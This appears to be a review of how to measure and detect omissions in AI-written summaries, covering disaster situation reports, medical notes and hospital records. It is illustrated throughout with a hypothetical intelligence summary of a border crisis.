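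A lenient marker can still rank systems correctly if it is equally lenient to all of them. Lawrie and colleagues compared human and automatic rankings of systems on coverage and found a Kendall's tau of 0.549, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. At that level, the two methods would put a pair of systems in the same order about 77% of the time. Upadhyay and colleagues found that automatic scores followed human ones well when averaged over all topics but varied more on individual topics. An agency could reasonably use automatic scores to choose between two products, but the scores are less reliable for an editor checking whether tonight's summary is complete, because that summary covers only one topic.

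Coverage scores are good at catching very large losses. In one of the runs that Zendel and colleagues submitted, a reviewing step prompted the model to add a citation to the first sentence of a 922-word draft. The model returned only the corrected sentence, which was 21 words long. The software accepted it as the whole report, and the coverage score for that topic was zero.

People who compare reports without a list of expected items can miss much subtler gaps, or may care less about them. On 13 of the 17 topics in the first batch, assessors preferred a system built on the open model GLM-5 to one built on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the GLM-5 system covered fewer of the expected items. On a question about school safety, it covered a quarter of the vital items and still won 13 of its 14 comparisons with other reports. The GLM-5 system's reports were shorter and easier to read.

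In the second batch, assessors first wrote their own lists of facts from the documents, and the GPT-5.6 system did better. This would be consistent with list-making helping people notice gaps, but the evidence is weak because the topics also changed and the difference in the second batch was not statistically significant.

Within a topic, longer answers also tended to score higher, with correlations between length and score of 0.42 to 0.72 depending on the list. The score does not penalise length, so an agency that chose a system purely on coverage might get summaries that a minister has no time to read.

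### Situation reports from five disasters

Kumar wrote one list of categories that could be used for any disaster, which avoids having to read the sources first and list the facts for each one. Kumar scored 121 professional reports and 261 machine-written ones on Cyclone Idai, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, an earthquake in Puebla, Mexico, and floods in Kerala, India. Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine reports, using up to 400 social media posts from a single day for each report. Half of the prompts included the names and definitions of the categories.

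To find the categories, a DeepSeek model labelled the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Idai. Software grouped similar labels, and Kumar reviewed the 25 groups that appeared in the most reports and merged them into 15 categories. These include casualties, displacement, damage, funding, access constraints, sourcing, and the report's own date and issuer. More than half of the labels never reached the review. No category covers doubts about unconfirmed figures, because the model had labelled such doubts inconsistently and they ended up in several small groups. This omission would matter a great deal in intelligence, where a summary could present an untested agent's claim as settled without losing points.

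For each category, a model judge (a language model that assesses the text) gives a score *s* of 1, 0.5 or 0. Completeness is the average:

C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) ÷ m

Here *m* is the number of categories for which the judge returned a usable verdict, normally 15. A failed verdict is excluded rather than counted as zero, so if one fails and the other 14 are ten present, two partial and two absent, the score is 11/14, or 0.79.

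On Cyclone Idai, with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best group of machine reports averaged 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.852). The other three judges all scored the professional reports higher. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, gave them 0.845 and the best machine group 0.819.

The professional scores were probably too low, because the judges received only the first 20,000 characters of each report. When Gemini rescored 12 of the long reports using their full text, their average rose by 0.056, about nine times the machine's lead. Professional reports do not reach 1.0, partly because some are short updates not meant to cover everything. Kumar therefore compares machine reports with the professional average instead of a perfect score.

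The machine reports looked much worse on specific figures. On Idai, Irma and Maria, they contained between 5.4% and 11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day. For deaths, injuries and missing people, they contained between 12.5% and 52.1%. A report can do well on categories and badly on figures because any substantive content about casualties satisfies the casualties category, even without the official number.

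Likewise, in the border case, if the list had an entry for "state of reserve units", a sentence saying that two reserve brigades had left their barracks would probably get full marks without mentioning ammunition. A general list can show that a summary skipped a whole subject, but finding one missing fact requires an entry for that fact.

### When the sources are incomplete

The models missed most of these figures because the posts they were summarising didn't contain them. Kumar searched each day's posts for the official figures and found exact matches for only 14.3% to 19.6% of them on the three main disasters. Many of these matches were coincidences, and only 4 of the 25 that Kumar checked by hand referred to the same thing. The software also missed some figures, as 5 of 50 figures it had marked as absent were in the posts. Applying both error rates suggests that roughly a tenth of the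 official figures were in the posts, though the samples are small.

Between 85.4% and 90.1% of the figures in the machine reports matched figures in the posts, so the models mostly repeated what they had been given. Of 25 matches checked by hand, 24 were correct. A better model could not have recovered the official figures that were missing from the posts.

Completeness can therefore be measured against the reports the model received or against everything the agency holds. Suppose a filter had held back five more border reports, each with one key item that appeared nowhere else. Coverage of the 200 reports the model received would still be 17/20, or 0.85, but coverage of everything the agency holds would be 17/25, or 0.68. The first figure is the fair one for judging the summariser, though the second matters more to the minister. Neither accounts for information the agency never collected.

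Kumar suggests testing reporting tools on past emergencies and comparing their figures with official reports from the same day. An intelligence agency could run a similar test on a past crisis, using better information that became available later as the standard. The test would reveal gaps in collection and filtering as well as in the summary, but the agency would need a further step to identify which stage caused each gap.

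For every disaster, the machine reports gave details about the report itself, such as its date, issuing organisation and number, less often than the professional reports did. Kumar had four judges score Idai and two score each of the other disasters, and the gap appeared in all 12 combinations of judge and disaster, ranging from 0.20 to 0.46. This isn't surprising, because social media posts don't contain an official report's serial number. The issuing office can easily add these details itself.

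Gaps in the substance were less predictable. In GPT-5.6 Luna's scoring, machine reports on Idai fell far below professional ones on displaced people (by 0.288), but those on Irma scored slightly higher. An agency that tested a summariser on one border crisis could easily misjudge what it would omit in the next.

### Word overlap and general ratings

Many developers avoid making a list by comparing the machine's text with a reference text written by a person. ROUGE scores count shared words or word sequences, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context. Both are automatic and inexpensive to run. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau found that rankings based on shared words had an average correlation with pyramid rankings of between 0.12 and 0.35, below the 0.85 needed to treat the two as interchangeable.

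Kumar's results are worse. ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share, had no significant relation to completeness on any of the three main disasters. BERTScore correlated negatively with completeness, at between −0.43 and −0.47, so more complete reports tended to get lower scores. Length explains part of this, because complete reports are longer and BERTScore seems to penalise the extra material. On Idai, the correlation was still −0.25 after Kumar allowed for length. This affects real comparisons, such as a 2026 competition for automatic situation reports that ranked its entrants by an average of BERTScore and BLEURT, a similarity measure Kumar did not test.

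Similarity scores have also misled researchers working on intelligence-style material. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, used three exercise cases in which analysts piece together a plot from dozens of short field reports. They compared a model's account of one case, Atlantic Storm, with the correct solution, the solutions to the other two cases and random text.

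| Atlantic Storm account compared with | BERTScore | METEOR | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Storm solution | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Crescent solution | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Manpad solution | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Random text | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

BERTScore barely distinguished the right case from the wrong ones, or even from random text. METEOR, another word-matching score, did little better. Yousuf and colleagues attribute this to the themes, vocabulary and phrases that such reports share. ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, did separate the cases, so it can at least identify the subject. Finding an omission is much harder. If the border summary were 500 words long, removing a ten-word sentence about the ammunition would leave 98% of the text unchanged.

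Yousuf and colleagues recommend using larger language models as evaluators instead. Kumar's results suggest that this works only if the model gets a specific question. When Kumar asked Gemini for a general rating from 1 to 10 based on usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility, more complete summaries got slightly higher ratings on Idai and lower ratings on Irma and Maria. None of these relationships was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But when Gemini judged one category at a time, it agreed with Kumar's blind marks on 91 of 100 items. Kumar had also approved the categories, so an independent marker might agree with Gemini less often.

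## Medical notes: asking a second model what is missing

Kumar's judge worked through a list of categories. An agency could instead give a second model the sources and the summary and ask whether anything important is missing. Companies that evaluate AI medical notes already use model judges this way. These judges are good at spotting false statements but poor at spotting omissions. Rewording the question barely helps, but breaking it into many small questions helps more.

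### Models that miss deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a very simple version of the task. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked them to list the missing lines. The F1 score falls if a model lists lines that are not missing, so copying out the whole original doesn't earn a high score. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

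Insertions were much easier to detect than deletions. When the researchers added lines from *Harry Potter* at the same rate, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. On deletions, their scores fell by an average of 56.9%. Part of that gap may come from the choice of insertions, since lines from a novel stand out in a poem or in code.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of spotting deleted lines to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on the relevant parts of its input, because a deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The result fits the explanation, but the marker also shows where the gap is, which would help whatever the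 cause. Nobody can add such markers to a real summary without already knowing what is missing.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone looking for a single fact.

These models are well out of date. A current model that can run code should find the test easy, because a short program can compare two versions of a document line by line. That method doesn't work on a summary, which rewords its sources, so tests on related tasks are a better guide. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys, which list the acceptable answers to a question. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. They also raised false alarms on keys without errors, so some of those catches were luck. Chen and colleagues subtracted the false alarms and put detection at 0.30 for wrongly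 included answers and 0.09 for missing ones. The second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked three models, including GPT-5 Mini, whether medical chatbots' answers to patients were complete. The models did little or no better than chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers. Even when a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the model flagged a missing warning about pre-eclampsia. If a model flagged the border summary as incomplete but gave the wrong reason, an editor could add a less important fact and send the summary out without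 mentioning the ammunition.

### Building notes with a known gap

To measure how well judges find omissions, a tester needs notes that are known to lack a particular fact. Fox and colleagues first looked at two public collections of mock consultations, in which each transcript comes with a clinician's note. Researchers commonly treat these reference notes as the right answer and score machine-written notes against them.

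An audit of 98 reference notes found that every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that could matter to the patient's care. The British notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the American ones 7.1. Over half of the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts. The auditor was a single model applying a strict standard, and the British notes are terse by design, so the clinicians did not necessarily write bad notes. But a note that leaves out facts can't be the standard for finding omissions. An agency would have the same problem if it scored machine summaries against ones its analysts had written in a hurry.

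Fox and colleagues therefore built the key from the transcripts, in four steps:

1. A model read only the transcript and listed the facts a complete note should contain, with a supporting quote for each.
2. Three further model calls looked for unsupported facts, misjudged importance, and information that could not have come from the transcript.
3. A model used the list to repair the clinician's note, which gave a "clean" note.
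4. Models mapped every place where the clean note stated a given fact. The researchers then had the fact deleted, and models from two families checked that it was gone and that the note still read naturally.

The first step seems to work well. The researchers had written 30 of the consultations themselves and listed the facts in each. For the 27 where the model's list passed the checks, the model found 646 of the researchers' 650 facts, plus 13 important facts that their lists lacked.

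Deleting a fact was harder than expected because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the medical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed the checks. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each with a flawed note and a clean version of the same note. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered one. The main results use 495 pairs, of which 293 are omissions.

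### Two ways to score a judge

The first measure asks whether the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin. A tie counts as half:

ranking score = share of pairs ranked correctly + ½ × share of pairs tied

The best of the ordinary judges ranked 43% of the omission pairs correctly and tied on 41%. With ties counted as half, its ranking score was about 0.63. A judge that gave every note the same mark would score 0.5.

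An agency never has a complete version of the summary it is checking, so a good ranking score shows only that a judge has some ability to build on. In the second, more practical measure, the judge sees a single note and either flags it or doesn't, which gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues call a judge usable if its detection rate is clearly above its false-alarm rate and it flags no more than 10% of clean notes.

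### What rewording, scoring and voting changed

The researchers tested eight designs, which combined three choices: whether the judge checked the note only for unsupported statements or also for missing content, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times with the answers averaged. All eight designs used the same GPT model, with no reasoning before the answer.

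The ranking scores were 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The design that scored lowest on omissions did no better than chance, even with the complete note available for comparison.

None of the eight judge designs was usable. Asking about missing content raised the ranking score on omissions by about 0.05 on average, as did using a 0-to-10 scale, and asking eight times added about 0.04. On single notes, these changes mostly made the judges stricter or more lenient with everything. A judge that gave a single yes/no answer flagged 9.6% of notes with omissions when told to check only for unsupported statements. When also told to look for missing content, it flagged 40.3%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 8.9% to 31.8%.

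One change of wording, an instruction to report important omissions, helped a little. The researchers' company, Composo, uses a judge whose prompt includes a line saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding the instruction raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% in all three versions. The ranking score was still only 0.556 with the added instruction.

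Automatic prompt optimisation worked no better. The researchers used GEPA, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score well. One winning prompt raised the ranking score by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on 47 new ones. Another gained 0.4 points on the new consultations, far less than the variation between repeated runs of the same judge. An agency that tuned its prompts on a few past summaries could also easily mistake random variation for improvement.

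An earlier GEPA run had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This prompt seemed no better than the others, but the judge could give only a short answer without reasoning, so it could not follow the instruction.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues also built this procedure as a series of separate steps, which they call the pipeline:

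1. **Extract.** A model reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation. Software stops the run if it finds text from the note in the prompt, because the note could influence which facts the model lists.
2. **Audit and grade.** A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, which leaves about 38. It grades each one as critical, supporting or peripheral.
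3. **Check.** Another model reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It does not see the grades, since knowing that a fact is critical might change how hard it looks.
4. **Look again.** A model searches the note once more for any fact marked absent. It can reverse the verdict only by quoting the relevant words, and software confirms that the quote is really in the note.
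5. **Decide.** The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The fourth step reversed 79 of 299 verdicts in one test but hardly changed overall performance. The fifth, the critical-fact rule, mattered much more. It caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the coverage score, which is the average of the verdicts, caught 7.6% on the same notes and verdicts. Both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes the coverage score, which averaged 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) similarly argues that a safety-critical omission should cap the whole score, however good the rest is. It reviews other medical tests, including one in which models covered low-stakes items well but often omitted urgent ones, such as when to seek emergency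 care.

Judging each fact separately also helps more than supplying the list of facts. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's fact list but still asked for one overall score, its ranking score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline that skipped the audit but gave a verdict on each fact reached 0.786. Extra reasoning does not explain the difference, since an ordinary judge with the list and a large reasoning allowance reached only 0.699.

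The other successful method uses the prompt from the early GEPA run but lets the model reason. Each run takes a single call, and the method flags a note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs. The table compares both methods with two of the ordinary judges.

| Method | Ranking score, omissions | Ranking score, added or altered content | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
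|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge, 0-to-10 score | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best ordinary judge, yes/no | 0.591 | 0.869 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods did better on critical omissions, with the pipeline catching 39.7% of them and the single call 58.9%. The single call also cost less, at about 5 cents a note compared with 45 cents for the pipeline.

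But an editor who sees a score below 10 learns only that something may be wrong, whereas the pipeline identifies the missing fact, grades it and quotes the source. Rereading the transcript to check a short medical note is tolerable, but checking the border summary would mean rereading 200 reports. An intelligence agency might therefore reasonably prefer the pipeline, despite its lower detection rate.

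Neither method is easy to adjust. If the pipeline also flags notes with a missing "supporting" fact, it catches 59.0% of the omissions but flags 35.7% of clean notes. A stricter threshold on the single call cuts false alarms to 0.9% but also cuts detection to 14.3%. The pipeline also needs a separate check for false statements, because an invented sentence does not remove any of the listed facts.

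The grades are debatable too. A physician on the research team reviewed ten facts that had triggered the pipeline and at first considered only one critical. With more context, the number rose to six, and the physician considered all ten clinically relevant.

### Whether the test favoured the pipeline

The pipeline works much like the procedure that built the benchmark. Both list facts from the transcript, and they use some of the same models. The pipeline might therefore do well because of this similarity rather than because it is good at finding omissions.

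Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder method, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, ranked omission pairs about as well as the pipeline without the audit. This makes shared prompts or models an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a benchmark that favours fact lists in general, since the cruder method also uses a fact list.

They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which judgment came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline all ten times. This is encouraging, but ten notes is a small sample, and the physician was one of the authors, whose company sells evaluation tools. No outside clinician has reviewed the judges' decisions. The finding that ordinary judges miss omissions is better supported, because DeLucia and colleagues reached it independently.

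Part of the work was repeated with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from a second family. In the two ordinary designs tested, it scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so the gap is not limited to the GPT model. Gemini was better on single notes, though. On the same notes, an ordinary Gemini judge caught 16.5% of the omissions and the pipeline with Gemini as its checker caught 22.1%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. If newer models continue this trend, the simple question may become more competitive.

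### Results on real notes

The strongest answer to the circularity objection comes from unedited notes. Fox and colleagues ran the judges on 261 notes from their companion census of three commercial scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 and found nothing wrong in the other 174.

Both methods flagged far more notes than before. The pipeline caught 51.7% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 22.4% of the others. The single call caught 85.1% of the notes with omissions and flagged 44.2% of the others. Real notes are usually incomplete in several small ways, whereas each benchmark note lacks one fact. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 from each benchmark note. Some of the false alarms may therefore be omissions that the census missed.

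With its threshold lowered to flag only scores below 8, the single call caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same notes. They did not adjust the pipeline's grading, so it has no comparable figure. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with omissions, and in 34 of them it named a fact that appeared to match the panel's finding, based on a rough comparison of the wording.

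An agency would have to set its own thresholds rather than simply adopt the published ones. It would need to use summaries it knew to be complete, and someone would have to read all the sources to confirm that they were.

### Facts that survive in the wrong place

Both methods fail when a note is missing the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. The benchmark has 57 such notes. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single call flagged four, or 7.0%, which is about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

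In 55 of the 61 cases in the full benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading. The judges were arguably right not to report anything missing from these notes, but a reader in a hurry might not look under that heading. Suppose the border summary runs to six pages and mentions the live ammunition only in a paragraph on logistics on page five. A minister who reads only the key judgements on page one will miss it, yet a check of the whole document will mark it as present.

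Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately, though they have not tested this. For an intelligence summary, the simplest version would be to run the check for critical items on the key judgements alone.

### How much an unflagged summary can be trusted

Suppose 30% of an agency's summaries have an omission and the single call performs as it did on the benchmark. Out of 1,000 summaries, it would flag about 111 of the 300 incomplete ones and 43 of the 700 complete ones, so 72% of its flags would be right.

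It passes the other 189 incomplete summaries and 657 complete ones. The share of unflagged summaries that are incomplete is therefore:

189 ÷ (189 + 657) = 22%

A summary with a 30% chance of being incomplete before the check still has a 22% chance after passing it. With the pipeline, which flags less, the chance after passing is 25%. With the single call's adjusted results on real notes, it is 23%.

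The share of passed summaries that are incomplete depends heavily on how common omissions are. If 10% of all summaries have an omission, 7% of the summaries that the single call passes are incomplete. If half have one, 40% are. An agency that doesn't know its own omission rate therefore can't say how likely an unflagged summary is to be complete. The check is still worth running for the 111 incomplete summaries it finds, provided that nobody marks the rest as complete.

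### Fact lists for conflicting reports

The medical method treats the transcript as the truth, since the note only has to record what doctor and patient said. Intelligence reports can contradict one another, repeat the same rumour or contain deliberate lies. A list of facts would have to become a list of claims, each with its source. For the border crisis, three entries might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Conflicts with | Importance if true | What the summary should carry |
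|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reserve brigades are leaving for a scheduled exercise | Defence ministry announcement | Live ammunition report | Critical | The claim, attributed to the ministry |
| Reserve units have drawn live ammunition | One untested agent | Exercise announcement | Critical | The claim and the doubt about the agent |
| A brigade has left its barracks | Intercept, repeated in a second report | None | Critical | The claim, counted as one source |

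Importance and credibility need separate columns. If the model graded them together, it might mark the ammunition report as minor because the agent is untested. The medical audit removes duplicate claims, but an intelligence list should record every report behind a claim, because two independent sources are stronger evidence than one source repeated twice. The list should also include the conflict between the first two claims as a key item. Otherwise, a summary could include both the exercise and the ammunition, pages apart, and the minister might not realize that they point to opposite conclusions.

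Deception makes it harder to say what counts as an omission. An analyst may have good reason to leave out a report that looks planted, and a check that required every critical claim would help the adversary get that report to the minister. A better rule would require either including the claim with a warning or recording a reason for leaving it out. If the reason is suspected deception, an editor should decide whether the minister needs to know about the attempt.

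A longer list would also raise more false alarms. The pipeline flagged 2.7% of clean notes when it checked about 38 facts in each. If a list for 200 reports were 50 times as long, with 1,900 claims, and each claim carried the same independent risk of a false alarm, the pipeline would flag about 75% of complete summaries. The agency would have to reserve the critical grade for a few claims, chosen with the reader's decision in mind.

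But a short list may also leave out the ammunition. Chen and colleagues found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the full list. With time to reason, GPT-5.1 closed nearly all of that gap when a simple rule defined the list, such as words of more than eight letters. No simple rule like that defines what could change a minister's mind about a border crisis.

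Extracting claims from one report at a time should help, since each input would then be closer in length to a medical consultation. At the prices Fox and colleagues paid, extraction and auditing for 200 reports of that length would cost about $80, which is little compared with the cost of an analyst's time. The model might still treat the ammunition as routine when processing report 168 alone, because the fact becomes alarming only alongside the reports of troop movements. The model or analyst grading the claims would therefore need to see them all together.

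## Hospital records: learning from past summaries what belongs

A model or an analyst needs some standard of importance to grade claims by. Hospitals can get one from their own files, because doctors have summarised patients' stays by hand for decades, and each summary shows what a professional thought worth including. Lin and colleagues trained OmitEHR, their omission detector, on such summaries. Intelligence agencies could use their archives of finished reports in the same way, at least for the kinds of event that analysts have reported before.

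### Why a list of absent facts is useless

In the records that Lin and colleagues used, an average hospital stay produced about 580 sentences of notes. The doctors' own summaries stated 5.9% of those sentences directly, reflected another 30.5% indirectly and left out the rest. A checker that flagged every missing sentence would therefore raise about 370 flags against a doctor's summary. In the border case it would list thousands of statements, and a reader would have to search them for the mention of live ammunition.

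### From old summaries to a ranking

OmitEHR ranks sentences by salience before it looks for gaps. It works in four steps, and the first two happen once, before anyone uses the system:

1. GPT-5-mini compares every sentence in the notes from 5,000 admissions, 2.9 million sentences in all, with the doctor's summary of the same stay. It marks directly stated sentences 2, indirectly reflected ones 1 and missing ones 0.
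2. A much smaller model learns to predict, from the notes alone, which sentences will get a 1 or a 2. It uses the wording of each sentence, its position in the record, the type of note and how often the sentence recurs.
3. For a new patient, the small model scores every sentence and keeps the 100 with the highest scores.
4. A language model checks those 100 against the machine-written summary, using the same three labels. Any sentence that gets a 0 becomes a candidate omission.

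Suppose a doctor's summary lists the probable causes of a patient's breathlessness. A note listing the same causes gets a 2, a note that the breathlessness had worsened over three days gets a 1, and a note that everything else was normal gets a 0.

The candidates are the overlap of two sets:

O(B) = TopK(S) ∩ {s ∈ S : c(s, B) = 0}

Here S is the set of source sentences, B is the machine-written summary, TopK(S) is the K sentences with the highest salience scores, and c(s, B) is the coverage label. The candidate omissions are the sentences in TopK(S) that are absent from the summary. With K set at 100, a sentence ranked 101st can't become a candidate, even if its content is clearly missing from the summary.

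### How good the ranking is

OmitEHR was tested on pairs of sentences from the same record, one covered by the doctor's summary and one not. It scored the covered sentence higher 82.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for GPT-5-mini, which was asked to judge importance directly. This test favours OmitEHR because the answer key used the same kind of labels OmitEHR was trained to predict. On 300 sentences that clinicians labelled themselves, GPT-5-mini did better, by 85.7% to 82.0%, although that difference could be due to chance.

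The words in a sentence reveal much about whether it belongs in a summary. A simple model that used only which words a sentence contained scored 76.7%. OmitEHR scored just 0.3 percentage points higher when it read each sentence with the rest of the stay's records than when it read the sentence alone. This is discouraging for intelligence work, where the ammunition report matters because of the troop movements described in other reports. But hospital notes may need context less, since a sentence about a stroke is important wherever it appears.

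The top 100 sentences contained 52% of those that the doctors' summaries had covered. The share was limited largely because an average record had about 220 such sentences, which no ranking could fit into 100 places. Raising K to 200 increased the share to 76% but required twice as many coverage checks.

### What two clinicians confirmed

For the main test, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays. They then ran OmitEHR and a comparison pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. Both used the same coverage check. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each system for each summary, without knowing which system had produced them.

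| | OmitEHR | Model judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Candidates confirmed by both | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's advantage came from candidates ranked below the first. For the top candidate, the two systems scored about the same (48% for OmitEHR and 52% for the other pipeline), so an editor with time to check only one flag per summary would gain nothing from the trained ranking.

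Of the 179 OmitEHR candidates that at least one clinician rejected, 82% were rejected as unimportant and 37% as already covered by the summary. Even with training on thousands of examples, judging importance remains harder than recognizing what the summary already covers.

The review measured how many flags were right, but not what share of the omissions the system found. A system that found six of a summary's seven omissions would score the same as one that found six of sixty. To measure the share found, clinicians would have had to read all 580 or so sentences of each record.

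The 56.4% may also be too high. The clinicians had not treated these patients, so each candidate came with a short machine-written explanation of what it added to the summary, which could have made the clinicians more likely to agree. The lists also included no harmless decoys to show how readily the clinicians said yes. Both problems affected the two systems alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either percentage. All the records came from internal medicine at one hospital.

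### Cost and time

Checking one summary took 17.7 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini as the coverage judge, or 19.5 seconds and $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a language model also judged the importance of every sentence, the check cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much and took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. Labelling the 5,000 admissions was a one-time cost of $678.

OmitEHR is cheap because it sends only 100 sentences to the large model, however long the record is. Running it on the 200 border reports would cost a small fraction of the roughly $80 needed to extract and audit a full list of claims. But if those reports contained 5,000 sentences in total, the coverage check would examine only 2% of them, compared with about 17% of an average hospital record. An agency would need a larger K, a better ranking, or both.

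### Choosing a cut-off that limits the misses

The number 100 is unrelated to how many omissions an agency can tolerate. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead set a tolerable miss rate first and then look for cut-offs that meet it.

CARE uses GPT-5-mini to rate every source sentence five times for importance and five times for whether the summary covers it. It shows a sentence to a reviewer if the sentence's average importance and average non-coverage each reach a threshold. The question is where to set the two thresholds.

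Conformal risk control sets such thresholds from past cases. The developer takes documents whose errors are already known, counts how many errors each threshold would have missed, adds a margin for chance, and picks the threshold that flags the least while meeting the target. The guarantee extends to new documents if they resemble the old ones. It holds even when the scores are poor, though poor scores lead to more flags.

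CARE uses this method in its standard form for fabrications, which need only one threshold. For omissions, it uses a related method called Learn-Then-Test:

1. The developers set the target. In the main experiments, no more than 15% of a document's omissions may go unflagged on average, with 95% confidence.
2. Before looking at any results, they put 441 pairs of thresholds in order, starting with the most permissive.
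3. They test the pairs in that order on the calibration documents and stop at the first one that fails to show convincingly that it meets the target.
4. Of the pairs that passed, they use the one that flags the fewest sentences.

Fixing the order in advance stops the developers from trying all 441 pairs and keeping one that did well by chance. The two thresholds also have to be tested together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold alone and added a coverage threshold afterwards, the average miss rate ranged from 18.8% to 49.8% and was above the target on all five of their collections.

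The method needs a minimum number of documents. If the true average miss rate were 15%, the chance of seeing no misses in n documents would be at most 0.85ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 19. A 15% target therefore needs at least 19 documents, a 5% target 59, and a 1% target 299, even if the system makes no mistakes on any of them. For an intelligence agency, each of those documents is a summary whose source reports somebody has read in full.

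### What the guarantee delivers

The five collections covered consultations, hospital stays, X-ray reports, discharge records and biomedical articles. The average miss rate was between 2.0% and 10.4%, well within the target. CARE flagged 89% to 92% of the labelled omissions.

This would have required reviewers to read a lot. They would have had to look at 26% and 29% of the source sentences in the two collections of short documents, and 62% to 72% in the three collections of long ones. For discharge records, that was an average of 236 sentences out of 358. An editor who had to reread two-thirds of the border reports would save little work compared with rereading all of them.

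Even then, between 56% and 94% of the long documents had at least one omission that CARE did not flag. The guarantee limits the average share of omissions that CARE misses and, like an unweighted coverage score, gives the ammunition no more weight than a minor item. The method can weight omissions by severity, but Bedi and colleagues had no clinically validated weights.

They also tried an earlier version of the system with three clinicians, all co-authors, who did 75 reviews. Without help, the clinicians found 70%, 63% and 20% of the labelled omissions, or 50.4% on average. With CARE, the clinician or the software identified 79.0% of omissions, and reviews took no longer. The 79.0% includes flags that the clinician may have ignored. Clinicians themselves highlighted only 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance, and their edited summaries were no more complete with the flags than without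 them. Only 17.7% of the flags matched a labelled omission, so it was reasonable to ignore many of them.

### When new cases stop resembling old ones

The guarantee assumes that new documents come from the same population as the calibration documents. Bedi and colleagues broke this assumption by applying the thresholds calibrated on each collection to the other four. The miss rate exceeded 15% in only one of the 20 transfers, where it was 15.5%. However, the thresholds were already cautious, which left room for some deterioration, and all five collections were medical or biomedical.

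Similar methods have done worse on other tasks, such as extracting names and answering questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, used them to decide when a model's answer was reliable enough to release. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 settings when the calibration data came from earlier in a collection than the test data, and in 14 of 16 when the test data came from a different collection. The second result partly reflects how hard the new material was, since the models got at least 40% of it wrong and the target was 10%.

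Thresholds that adjusted continually to observed errors reduced the number of settings with failures over time from 15 to one. An agency would struggle to copy this, because it seldom learns promptly what a summary left out.

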